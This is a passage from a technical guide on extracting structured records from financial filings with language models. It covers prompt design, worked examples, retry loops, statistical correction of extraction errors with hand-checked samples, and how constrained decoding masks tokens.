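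Verma tried two other prompts on Haiku. The emphatic one began with "CRITICAL", repeated the ban in capital letters and warned that the program would reject any reply starting with backticks. The other added a worked example of the format, though not of the task. It showed a toy two-field record, once unfenced and labeled correct, and once fenced and labeled incorrect.

| | Standard prompt | Emphatic prompt | Worked example |
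|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, including retries | 1,066 | 189 | 176 |
| In a code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Over a length limit, including those in fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |
| Rejected for any reason | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

Verma does not conclude which prompt works best, because the new prompts ran on fewer questions and after the main test had finished. But the new prompts probably reduced the number of fences. With the worked example, the pipeline requested at least 88 first replies and only 44 replies had fences, so at least half of the first replies had none. Under the standard prompt, every first reply in every batch had a fence.

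The rejection rate fell by less than the fence rate because many replies also contained text that was too long. When Verma included the length errors hidden inside fences, the total was nearly the same with both prompts. Counting only visible length errors could make the new prompt look harmful, because these rose from 14.4% with the standard prompt to 22.7% with the worked example.

Some of these limits were too tight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote between 251 and 315 characters in a field limited to 250. When Verma checked the same 178 stored replies against a schema with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. In such cases the specification does need fixing, but in the schema rather than in the wording of the prompt.

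### Valid records with wrong values

Better instructions can improve the extracted values as well as the format. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave notices and requests to borrow equipment. It compared five ways of asking for a structured record of each email. Some included the schema and an example in the prompt. Others used JSON mode, a server setting that requests JSON without specifying the fields, or *constrained decoding*, in which the server receives the schema and enforces it during generation.

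| What the researchers used | Fully correct records | Wrong or extra values | Missing fields or values | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON mode only | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Prompt with schema and example | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| JSON mode and that prompt | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Enforced schema only | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Enforced schema and that prompt | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

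Each row covers 21,890 replies. The server received the schema in both of the last two rows, so they differ only in the prompt. Putting the schema and an example in the prompt as well produced 25% more fully correct records and 29% fewer wrong or extra values. The study always added the two together, so the effect of the example can't be separated from that of the schema.

Adding enforcement to the prompt cut failed replies from 1,597 to 18 but raised wrong or extra values from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that rise comes from how the study counted errors. An unreadable reply counts as one failure and adds no wrong values, but once it becomes readable, each of its wrong fields counts separately.

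That can't explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 14B. With the prompt alone, only one of its 995 replies failed, so enforcement had almost no failures to fix. Yet its fully correct records fell from 433 to 364 when the researchers added enforcement. Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that the extra enforcement shifts the work from repairing the format to checking the values.

The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. The researchers awarded 10 points for a correct record and deducted 15 for a failed reply, 2 for a missing value and 1 for a wrong one. On this scale, the prompt alone was best for 11 models and the prompt with an enforced schema for eight. An economist might penalize wrong values more heavily because they are harder to notice, which would favor the prompt alone.

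The emails contained a value for every field in the schema, so the benchmark can't show whether a prompt stops a model from inventing missing values.

### What worked examples add

Extraction studies often report an *F1 score*, which combines *precision*, the share of returned values that are right, and *recall*, the share of expected values that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model with 81.3% precision and 75.7% recall has an F1 score of 78.4%.

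*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) measured the effect of examples on extraction from 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices. The invoices had six layouts, with 51 to 75 fields each.

| Prompt | Layouts in the test | F1, Gemini 1.5 Pro | F1, Mistral-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | All six | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| One example | The five others | 90.1% | 94.9% |
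| Three examples | The three others | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| Three examples with tables | Three with scattered columns | 97.0% | 95.5% |

The test invoices differ between rows because the researchers left out any layout that appeared in an example. This difference probably doesn't explain the gains, because the layout they removed first had the highest precision without examples, and the layout with the lowest precision stayed in every test.

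The examples probably helped because the fields were easy to confuse. The schema had one code for the customer's name on the letter and another for the name in the contract. It also had separate codes for the same date written as "12 de enero de 2021", "12/01/2021" and "12.01.2021". A completed record can show these distinctions more easily than a list of rules. The researchers also tried marking each value in the example with its code, but this added only 0.6 points for Gemini.

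Asking for one field at a time gave F1 scores of about 95% for both models, no better than a prompt with three examples, and required 83 requests per invoice. Sampling settings mattered far less than examples. Gemini's F1 score varied by only 0.58 points across 19 combinations of temperature and related settings. Run-to-run variation may account for much of that range, since the score for the prompt without examples at temperature zero appears twice in the results, as 77.99% and 78.39%.

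One example also raised Mistral-small's recall from 90% to 100% and its precision from 77% to 90%. Gómez and Sánchez suggest that the remaining errors come from the model filling in fields the invoice lacks. But they scored only the fields each layout contains, so some of these errors may instead be misread values.

Examples can also help models newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) used Gemini 3.7 Flash to extract data from 424 graphics. Removing the single example from the prompt lowered the F1 score from 82.2% to 74.7%. Shuffling the blocks of rules, or replacing descriptions of the model's role with neutral ones, changed the score by less than 0.1 percentage points.

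*Problem Solved?* (2025) found the opposite effect on documents with complicated layouts. The average F1 score across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 fell from 0.650 with no examples to 0.589 with one and 0.580 with five, and every model did worse with examples. The results may differ because the invoice examples resolved ambiguities, while examples for clearer fields mostly add text that can interfere with extraction. No study has tested this directly on both kinds of document.

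Longer field descriptions also help some models and hurt others. *CienaLLM* (Vela-Tambo, Gracia and Dominguez-Castro, 2025) used 12 open models to identify four kinds of drought damage in Spanish news articles. Replacing short category names with full descriptions raised the F1 score of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.021, but the 3-billion-parameter models did better with the short names.

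### When examples mislead

A model can copy a value from the example instead of reading the document. In the economist's pipeline, the tool maker's record might show debt of 31500000, which is the figure for the company in the example. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) studied this behavior with small puzzles. In one, the model had to count the vowels in a word, and the correct answer for "Florida" was 3. A model that copies returns 1 or 2, because those numbers appear in the examples. The study found that models often made such errors, particularly smaller models.

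*From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested 17 models on constructing a word form that wasn't in the prompt, and compared the probability each model gave to the correct form with the probability it gave to a form copied from the prompt. Six models gave the copied form at least 70% of the combined probability, and eight gave it 30% or less. Models that could construct the missing form were less likely to copy.

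These puzzles require the model to produce something new, whereas extraction mostly requires copying from the right place, so the puzzle error rates may not apply to extraction. The economist can easily check whether the model is copying from the example by using unusual figures in it and searching the final table for them. If 31500000 appears in 40 of the 10,000 rows, the model almost certainly copied it from the example.

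Examples may also transfer poorly to new layouts, though the measured losses are small. In the invoice study, Gemini's score was only 0.7 points lower when the examples looked quite different from the test invoices. In *Problem Solved?*, one example reduced GPT-3.5's F1 score by 0.064 on documents with a single template and by 0.079 on documents with unseen templates. For GPT-4o, the loss was 0.062 in both cases. Gómez and Sánchez also cite an older method, a classifier trained on labeled invoices, whose precision fell much more, from 91.9% on familiar layouts to 67.2% on a new one.

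Documents with similar layouts can follow different rules. *EvoKIE* (2026) examines a system that searches for examples whose text and layout resemble the new document. In one case, the correct output depended on whether the billed customer's name matched the name in the "CLIENT" field. The system retrieved invoices that looked similar but followed different rules. Financial filings have the same problem. Two companies may use almost identical debt tables even though only one includes debt due within a year in its total. An example from the first company could lead the model to misread the second company's table.

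The choice of examples can also change the results. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) used three examples to extract fields from scanned forms but varied which three. Scores changed for both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Sets of simple examples did worse on average than a representative selection, but making the examples harder didn't steadily improve the results. *TraceLLM* (2026) tried five random sets of examples on a different task, linking software requirements to one another. Its scores varied by 0.03 to 0.08, and some sets did worse than no examples at all.

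The chemistry study found no such effect. Two alternative examples in the same format gave F1 scores of 82.2% and 82.1%, almost the same as the original example's score. An economist can't know in advance which result applies to debt figures, but could find out by comparing several sets of examples on documents with known answers. Rerunning the pipeline with the same prompt won't show this.

### Repairing replies

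When a model ignores an instruction, the program can often fix the reply. A *tolerant parser* removes code fences, skips any text before the first brace and deletes stray commas before reading the record. For Gemma's mathematics answers, Galeone and colleagues recovered the right answer from 88.4% of the original replies with a more forgiving parser, about the same as the average of 87.4% after rewriting the prompt. In Verma's tests, removing code fences would have raised the share of valid first replies from 75.7% to 85.8%.

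Tolerant parsing has risks. If a reply contains a draft record followed by a corrected one, a parser that takes the first record will save the wrong values. If a reply breaks off early, a parser that closes the open brackets will produce a valid record with some fields missing. The program should therefore log every repair.

If the parser can't fix the reply, the program can return it to the model with the error message, as Verma's does. This *validate-and-retry loop* repaired 679 of the 704 first replies that failed. The loop can fail, as it did with some of Haiku's replies. After the first error message, 240 of Haiku's 475 replies passed, but 165 still had fences. From the third attempt onward, no reply had a fence, and every failure was a length error.

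In 24 cases Haiku used up all its attempts. All 24 first replies exceeded the length limit, but the parser stopped at the code fence, so the error message reported only unreadable JSON. In 23 of these cases, Haiku received the length error only once before its attempts ran out. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, so that the message covers both faults at once, but hasn't tested this.

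Every retry in the study included the error message, so Verma can't separate the message's effect from that of trying again. The message probably helped Haiku stop using fences, since Haiku had used one in all 475 first replies and would be unlikely to stop by chance.

Retries can multiply the cost of a project. *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) counted how many attempts models needed to extract experiments from 19 papers on metal alloys, as either Python code or JSON. The records were complex, with links between materials, processing steps and measurements.

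| Model | Average attempts, Python | Average attempts, JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5 | 2.2 |

At 3.6 attempts each, 10,000 filings would take 36,000 requests. The economist's four-field record is much simpler, so it should need fewer. Chong and Colindres credit the lower counts for Python partly to error messages that identify the faulty object. But their JSON error messages also identified it, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

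More attempts didn't clearly mean worse values. The correlation between attempts and F1 score was −0.23, which the researchers call inconclusive, and Gemini models often needed the most attempts but had the highest scores. Still, a successful retry only means that the record satisfies the validator. One check in the benchmark requires the metal percentages in an alloy to add up to 100, so a model that has misread one percentage could pass by changing another. Verma didn't check whether the repaired records contained the right values. Records that fail every attempt drop out of the data, which can bias the analysis.

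*Two-step extraction* separates reading from formatting. The model first finds the information and answers in ordinary text, then turns that text into JSON in response to a second request. Vela-Tambo and colleagues compared this with a single request in 384 combinations of model, prompt and method. The average share of unreadable replies fell from 4.0% to 0.7%. Most of the improvement came from two small Llama models, whose failure rates had averaged 13% and 19%. Qwen and Gemma models already failed less than 1% of the time.

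The second request increased the average time per article from 10.2 to 16.1 seconds. Among readable replies, the F1 score was almost the same with one step (0.803) as with two (0.808). But each record in this study had only four yes-or-no fields, which left little room for copying errors. In a financial pipeline, the model would have to copy figures such as 412600000 in the second request, and a record with a dropped zero would still match the schema.

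## The case for treating extracted values as measurements with error

Even with a repeatable server, a careful prompt and a retry loop, some wrong values will get through. Econometricians and statisticians treat each extracted value as a measurement that may differ from the truth, like an answer in a survey. They study how the errors affect the final estimate and how to correct it without finding every wrong value. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, prove that a model's outputs can safely replace human reading in every analysis only if they match the human reading on every document. Since no model is that accurate, they recommend checking a small random sample by hand and using it to correct the estimate.

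Suppose the economist adds a yes/no field to the schema that records whether each company breached a loan covenant during the year. (A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a limit on total debt.) In truth, 2% of companies did. The pipeline detects 95% of the breaches, which is its *sensitivity*, and reports a breach for 3% of the companies that had none, which is its *false-positive rate*. In 10,000 filings, these rates would typically give:

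| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline reports a breach | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Pipeline reports no breach | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The pipeline is right about 97% of the filings, but the breach rate it reports is 4.84%, more than twice the true one.

### How errors change an estimate

False positives inflate any rare category. With a true share p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate q:

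reported share = s × p + q × (1 − p) = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0484

The second term is larger because there are 49 companies without a breach for every company with one. If half of all companies had breached a covenant, the same pipeline would report 49%, close to the true 50%. Adding more filings doesn't correct the error. With 10,000 filings, the *standard error*, which is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate, is only 0.21 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 5.3%, far above the true 2%.

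Errors do a different kind of damage when the extracted value is a predictor, as debt is in the economist's regression. Let x be the true log(debt) and x + e the extracted one, where the error e is random, meaning that it is unrelated to x and to everything else that affects investment (u). A regression slope is the covariance of the predictor and the outcome, divided by the variance of the predictor:

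slope = Cov(x + e, a + b × x + u) / Var(x + e) = b × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

The error increases the denominator but not the numerator, so the slope shrinks toward zero. Suppose log(debt) has a variance of 4, and 2% of the figures are wrong by a factor of 1,000, half of them too high and half too low. Each error is 6.9 on the log scale, so Var(e) is 0.02 × 6.9², or about 0.95. The estimated slope is then 4/4.95, or 81% of the true slope, and collecting more filings doesn't correct this.

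An error that is the same for every company doesn't affect the slope. If the pipeline read every dollar figure as thousands, every log(debt) would shift by 6.9, which would change the intercept a but not the slope b. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, simulated constant and random errors with a true slope of 0.50. The estimated slope was 0.49 without errors, 0.49 when every value of the predictor was one unit too high, and 0.29 with random errors.

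Averaging several runs removes only part of the shrinkage. If e has a part r that repeats on every run and a part v that varies independently between runs, the average of k runs has an error variance of Var(r) + Var(v)/k, so adding runs reduces only the second term.

High accuracy does little to prevent bias when the predictor is rare. Suppose companies that breach a covenant invest $10 million less than others on average, and the economist compares companies with and without a reported breach. Only 39% of the 484 reported breaches are real, so companies with a reported breach invest only about $3.9 million less than those without one. The comparison therefore understates the true difference by about 61%, even though the pipeline is 97% accurate. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to investment. Ludwig and colleagues show that if they are related, the estimated difference has a second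 source of bias, which can make it too large or too small.

When the extracted value is the outcome, what matters is whether the errors are related to the predictor. Let z be the predictor and y + e the extracted outcome. Then:

slope = Cov(z, y + e) / Var(z) = Cov(z, y) / Var(z) + Cov(z, e) / Var(z)

The first term is the slope the economist would get from correct values, and the second is the bias. If the errors are unrelated to z, they make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. *Differential error*, whose size or direction depends on other variables in the analysis, can create a relationship where none exists.

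For example, suppose half of the companies are small, and 2% of both small and large companies breached a covenant. Small companies write less standardized filings, so the pipeline's false-positive rate is 5% for them and 1% for large companies. The overall false-positive rate is still 3%, and the overall reported share still 4.84%. But the pipeline reports breaches at 6.80% of small companies and 2.88% of large ones. The difference of 3.92 points is about nine times its standard error, so the economist would report an effect of company size that doesn't exist.

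Accuracy alone can't show whether a regression's results are reliable. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate if its errors are related to the variables under study. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

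### Missing records and extreme values

Dropping unreadable replies causes bias when failure depends on the document. Let S be 1 if a filing gives a readable record and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the correct value. The average among readable records is E[S × Y] / E[S], where E means the average over all filings. Subtracting the true average, E[Y], gives the bias:

bias = Cov(S, Y) / E[S]

Suppose companies that breach covenants submit longer filings, and the pipeline fails on 30% of their filings but only 5% of the others. Of the 200 filings with a breach, 140 remain, along with 9,310 of the 9,800 without one. Even if every remaining value is correct, the breach rate falls from 2% to 1.48%. A page limit like the one that blocked ten credit agreements in the tests by Ferguson and colleagues can easily cause this kind of loss.

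In a regression of investment on debt, the effect of failed extractions depends on which variable causes the failures. The slope remains unbiased if filings fail only because of the company's debt and the relationship is linear at every level of debt, but not if they fail because of investment. Suppose low-debt companies invest either $8 million or $12 million, high-debt companies invest either $4 million or $8 million, and all four cases are equally common. If the companies that invest $12 million describe so many projects that their filings exceed the page limit and fail, the low-debt average drops from $10 million to $8 million, and the difference between the two groups' averages drops from $4 million to $2 million.

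A single extreme error can substantially change the average of thousands of values. Suppose 10,000 debt figures average $100 million, and the pipeline records one figure of $100 million as $100,000 million. The total rises by $99,900 million, so the average rises by about $10 million, or 10%.

The error would distort a regression on debt in dollars more than the economist's regression, which uses log(debt). If the correct dollar figures have a standard deviation of $100 million, the one wrong figure increases their variance about a hundredfold. Unless that company's investment is also unusual, the slope shrinks to about 1% of its true value. On the log scale, the same error is only 6.9, and one such error among 10,000 filings barely changes the slope.

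### Correcting the estimate with a hand-checked sample

Researchers often check that a model is accurate on some examples and then use its other outputs unchanged. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this heuristic validation and contrast it with statistical calibration, which uses human data to adjust the estimate. They discuss language models that simulate survey participants, but the argument also applies to extraction. Good results on some examples can't rule out systematic errors elsewhere, while calibration gives valid estimates if its stated assumptions hold.

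To correct the breach rate, the economist reads another 1,000 filings, chosen at random from the same population as the first 10,000, and runs the pipeline on them too. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimates the pipeline's average error from the hand-checked filings and subtracts it from the result for the others. If f is the pipeline's answer (1 for a breach, 0 for none) and Y is the correct answer:

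estimate = average of f over the 10,000 − average of (f − Y) over the 1,000

Suppose the hand-checked filings contain 24 breaches rather than the expected 20. The pipeline finds 23 of them, misses one, and reports 33 false ones, for a total of 56. It has overstated the count by 32, or 3.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.84% − 3.2% = 1.64%. This method is unbiased however inaccurate the pipeline is, because the pipeline's average answer has the same expected value in both sets of filings and cancels out.

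But in this example, the economist would do better to ignore the pipeline and report the 24 breaches in 1,000 filings, or 2.4%. The standard errors below come from formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) that require only the true share and the pipeline's error rates.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline alone | 4.84% | 0.21 points (with a bias of 2.84 points) |
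| Hand-checked filings alone | 2.40% | 0.44 points |
| Plain correction | 1.64% | 0.58 points |
| Tuned correction | 2.13% | 0.36 points |

The plain correction does worse than hand-checking alone because the pipeline makes more errors than there are breaches to count. A typical sample of 1,000 filings contains 20 breaches but about 30 pipeline errors, and both numbers vary by chance from one sample to the next. The plain correction replaces the uncertainty about the first number with the larger uncertainty about the second:

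hand-checked alone: Var(Y)/1,000 = 0.0196/1,000

plain correction: Var(f − Y)/1,000 + Var(f)/10,000 = 0.0296/1,000 + 0.0461/10,000

The square roots of these variances are 0.44 and 0.58 points. At this sensitivity, the plain correction would do better than hand-checking alone only if the false-positive rate were below about 1.6%. The correction can help a great deal with common categories. If half of all companies had breached a covenant, it would reduce the standard error from 1.58 to 0.81 points with the same pipeline.

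### Giving the pipeline less weight

The tuned version comes from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. It starts from the hand-checked result and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the pipeline's answers in the two sets of filings:

estimate = average of Y over the 1,000 + λ × (average of f over the 10,000 − average of f over the 1,000)

With λ = 0, this is the hand-checked result, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction. For n hand-checked and N other filings, the best weight is

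λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)) = 0.01803 / (1.1 × 0.04606) = 0.36

A weight well below one makes sense because only 39% of the reported breaches are real, so one extra reported breach is evidence of about 0.39 extra breaches. In the sample above, the pipeline reported breaches in 5.60% of the hand-checked filings and 4.84% of the others, which suggests that the hand-checked sample contains more breaches than usual. The plain correction lowers the 2.40% estimate by the full 0.76-point difference, which is too much. The tuned version lowers it by 0.27 points, to 2.13%.

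Without the pipeline, the economist would have to read almost 1,490 filings instead of 1,000 to reach the same precision. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of documents to check by hand falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones. R² is 0.36 here, which suggests a saving of 36%. The actual saving is 33%, because the rule assumes an almost unlimited supply of documents beyond those checked by hand.

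The claim in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from hand-checked data alone holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the exact variance for small ones. The economist has to estimate λ from the hand-checked filings, and with few of them that estimate can be so poor that the result is worse than using the hand-checked filings alone. For normally distributed data, the tuned version helps only if the correlation between the model's values and the correct ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of hand-checked filings. This threshold is about 0.24 with 20 filings and 0.03 with 1,000.

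The formula for normal data doesn't apply to a rare yes/no category, which can require far more documents. A random sample of 50 filings has a 36% chance of containing no covenant breach. If it contains none, the estimates of λ and the breach rate are both zero. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same documents to choose λ and calculate the standard error tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Their remedy is to split the hand-checked documents in half, choose λ on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

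### Correcting a regression

The same idea works for regressions. When the extracted value is the outcome, Ludwig and colleagues recommend running two regressions. The first regresses the pipeline's answers on z, using all the unchecked filings. The second regresses the pipeline's error on z, using the hand-checked filings. The second slope estimates Cov(z, e)/Var(z), the bias from differential error, so the economist subtracts it from the first slope.

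In the example with small and large companies, the first regression gives a false difference of 3.92 points. The second should also give about 3.92, so subtracting it removes the false difference on average. With 500 hand-checked filings of each kind, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the hand-checked filings alone. As with the breach rate, the pipeline makes too many errors for plain subtraction to improve precision. Ludwig and colleagues give a condition under which subtraction does improve it. In effect, the model's errors must vary much less than the correct values do.

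*Design-based supervised learning*, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, gives each document a corrected outcome that can go into an ordinary regression:

corrected outcome = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the correct answer, R is 1 for hand-checked documents and 0 for the rest, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the document for checking. The economist checks 1,000 of 11,000 filings, so π is 1/11. If g is simply the pipeline's answer, the corrected outcomes are:

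| Filing | Corrected outcome |
|---|---|
| Not checked | The pipeline's answer |
| Checked, pipeline correct | The pipeline's answer |
| Checked, false positive | 1 + 11 × (0 − 1) = −10 |
| Checked, missed breach | 0 + 11 × (1 − 0) = 11 |

A value of −10 makes no sense for a single company, but it cancels out the false positives that the economist hasn't found. For each false positive in the hand-checked sample, there are about ten among the unchecked filings.

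Egami and colleagues train a second, smaller model to predict the correct answer from the pipeline's answer and other facts about the document. They divide the documents into groups and predict the answers for each group with a model trained on the others, so that no document's own hand-checked answer influences its prediction. In the covenant example, the second model would learn to predict a breach probability of about 0.39 for documents with a reported breach and 0.001 for the rest. The resulting estimate of the breach rate is about as precise as the one from the tuned correction.

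The method also lets the economist check some kinds of filings at a higher rate than others. Suppose the economist reads all of the roughly 530 filings with a reported breach and a random 470 of the rest. By the same formulas, the standard error falls from 0.36 to about 0.2 points, because most of the errors are false positives and the economist now finds all of those. However, the 470 other filings will often contain no missed breach, and a confidence interval calculated from such a sample would be too narrow.

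Errors in a predictor, such as debt, require a different correction because they also change the denominator of the slope. If the errors are random, the economist can regress the true log(debt) on the extracted log(debt) in the hand-checked sample. That slope estimates the shrinkage (0.81 in the earlier example), and dividing the main slope by it undoes the bias. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, propose two more general solutions. One corrects the bias explicitly, and the other estimates the regression and the true values together. Of the six software packages that Fang and colleagues compare, only dsl and pspa correct errors in predictors as well as outcomes.

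### Keeping the model's probabilities

Chen and colleagues point out that the tuned correction makes the best possible use of yes/no answers in large samples. To do better with the same 1,000 hand-checked filings, the economist needs more information from the model. One option is to ask it for the probability of a breach instead of a yes or no. The model might give real breaches higher probabilities than false positives, and that difference is lost when the pipeline stores only "yes".

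In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested this on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, then compared regressions using these probabilities with regressions using only the most likely category. To measure the error in the regression slopes, they drew 2,000 samples of human labels for each comparison.

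| Correction | Comparisons in which probabilities did better | Change in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 9 | Mixed |
| Plain, as in prediction-powered inference | 9 of 9 | 3.4% to 20.8% lower |
| Design-based supervised learning | 9 of 9 | 0.6% to 4.1% lower |

Without correction, the probabilities were hardly better than single labels. Once human labels had corrected the overall level, the extra detail reduced the remaining error, so the probabilities didn't have to be accurate to help. In the news data, where five people had judged each sentence, more of them generally agreed with the model's category when its probability was higher, except for sentences the model classed as mixed.

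The plain correction's weakness also appears in real data. On comments and protests, it did worse than human labels alone in all six comparisons when it used single labels, but better in four of the six when it used probabilities. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities did better than human labels alone in all nine comparisons.

At small sample sizes, keeping the probabilities in design-based supervised learning reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences and protests. For comments, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to 6%. These reductions are modest, but keeping the probabilities requires only a change to the prompt and the schema. Wang and Li tested only categories, so their results apply to the covenant field but not necessarily to amounts such as debt.

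### What the corrections assume

All of these methods depend on how the researcher chooses the hand-checked documents.

| Method | Choice of hand-checked documents | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | At random from the same population as the rest | The hand-checked answers did not influence the model or the prompt |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | The same | The same, plus enough hand-checked documents to estimate λ |
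| Design-based supervised learning | With a known probability, above zero for every document | All documents are available before checking starts |
| Two regressions (Ludwig and colleagues) | At random | No training leakage, and a way of reading the documents that the researcher trusts |

The correction can be badly wrong if the hand-checked documents are chosen for convenience. Suppose the economist hand-checks 1,000 filings from large companies because they are easier to read. The pipeline's false-positive rate is only 1% for those companies, so it appears to overstate the breach rate by 0.88 percentage points instead of 2.84. The plain correction then gives 3.96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2% to 4.7%. The economist would report almost twice the true rate and could not detect the mistake from the hand-checked data.

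Checking only the filings with a reported breach is also a mistake. The economist would find every false positive but no missed breaches, because the other filings would have no chance of selection. If the true rate were 2%, the estimate would be 1.9% with a sensitivity of 95%, but 1% with a sensitivity of 50%.

Filings that produced no readable record belong in the random sample too. The economist can give them all a placeholder answer, such as "no breach", as long as the same rule applies to checked and unchecked filings. The correction then accounts for wrong placeholders as it does for any other error. Leaving the failed filings out of both groups would bring back the bias from missing records.

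The economist must measure error rates on hand-checked filings that were not used to improve the prompt. If the economist tries 20 prompts on the same 1,000 filings and keeps the best, that prompt will probably look more accurate than it is, partly because it happened to suit those filings. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10% to 20% of the labeled documents to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose between them and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. Any later change to the prompt or model can change the error rates, so the economist must run the same final pipeline on both the checked and the unchecked filings.

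*Training leakage* means that the model was trained on documents the researcher is using to test it. This matters most for forecasts, because a model trained on news of a company's later bankruptcy may seem to predict it from an old filing. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore information from after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. They recommend testing forecasts on documents published after the model's weights were released, which requires an open model. Leakage doesn't bias the economist's regression if the regression covers all the filings of interest or a random sample of them.

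A random sample can easily miss a rare but enormous error. Suppose the model records one of the 11,000 filings as having $100,000 million of debt instead of $100 million. The hand-checked sample has a 10 in 11 chance of missing this filing, in which case the plain correction leaves the average about 10% too high. If the sample includes it, the correction subtracts about $99.9 million from an average of $100 million, leaving almost nothing. The method is still unbiased because these errors balance out over many samples, but neither estimate is useful. The economist should look for impossible or extreme values before applying any correction.

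Hand-checking also has to be accurate. Egami and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels, and Wang and Li note that no correction can remove an error that the human labels share with the model's output. For example, if the economist and the pipeline both record a waived covenant breach as no breach, the corrected estimate will still leave out waived breaches.

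Even a perfect correction fixes only the average or the slope. The 294 false breaches stay in the table, and the economist still doesn't know which companies they belong to. A trader selling shares in every company with a reported breach, or an auditor verifying one company's debt, needs the individual values to be right.

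## Does forcing a valid format make the extracted values worse?

A retry loop asks again after the model returns an invalid record, while constrained decoding prevents most invalid records by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the required format. In the email tests by Tenckhoff and colleagues, constrained decoding nearly eliminated failed replies but left more wrong values in the data. Some researchers blame the blocking itself for such losses. The evidence suggests that blocking rarely turns a correct, valid record into a wrong one, but it can turn a visible failure into a wrong value that looks correct. Larger losses come from prompts that leave no room for reasoning, schemas that the provider rejects and records that are too long to finish.

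### How the software blocks a token

Before the model starts writing, the software compiles the schema into a *grammar*, the set of rules that acceptable text must follow. The economist's grammar requires an opening brace and then the name `"fiscal_year"` at the start. After `"long_term_debt":` it allows only a whole number or `null`.

While the model writes, an *incremental parser* reads the unfinished record and returns the tokens the grammar allows next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. If the record so far ends in `"long_term_debt": 150`, the next token can be more digits or a comma, but not a closing brace, because the research field is still missing. Tokens don't always line up with the grammar's units (one token may contain only half of `null`), so the software also tracks how much of the current word or number has been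 written.

The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step called *masking*, and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

masked probability of token t = p(t) / Z if t is allowed, and 0 if it isn't

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for the token, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Suppose the model sometimes writes the tool maker's debt as text, starting with a quotation mark and a dollar sign:

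| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `150` | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| `"$` | 0.30 | 0 |
| `175` | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| `null` | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Z is 0.70, so the software divides each allowed token's probability by 0.70. It then chooses a token in the usual way, by sampling or greedy decoding.

Masking makes code fences and stray commas impossible. But last year's figure, `175`, fits the grammar just as well as `150`, so its probability rises by the same factor. Masking also can't guarantee that the model finishes the record before it reaches its length limit.

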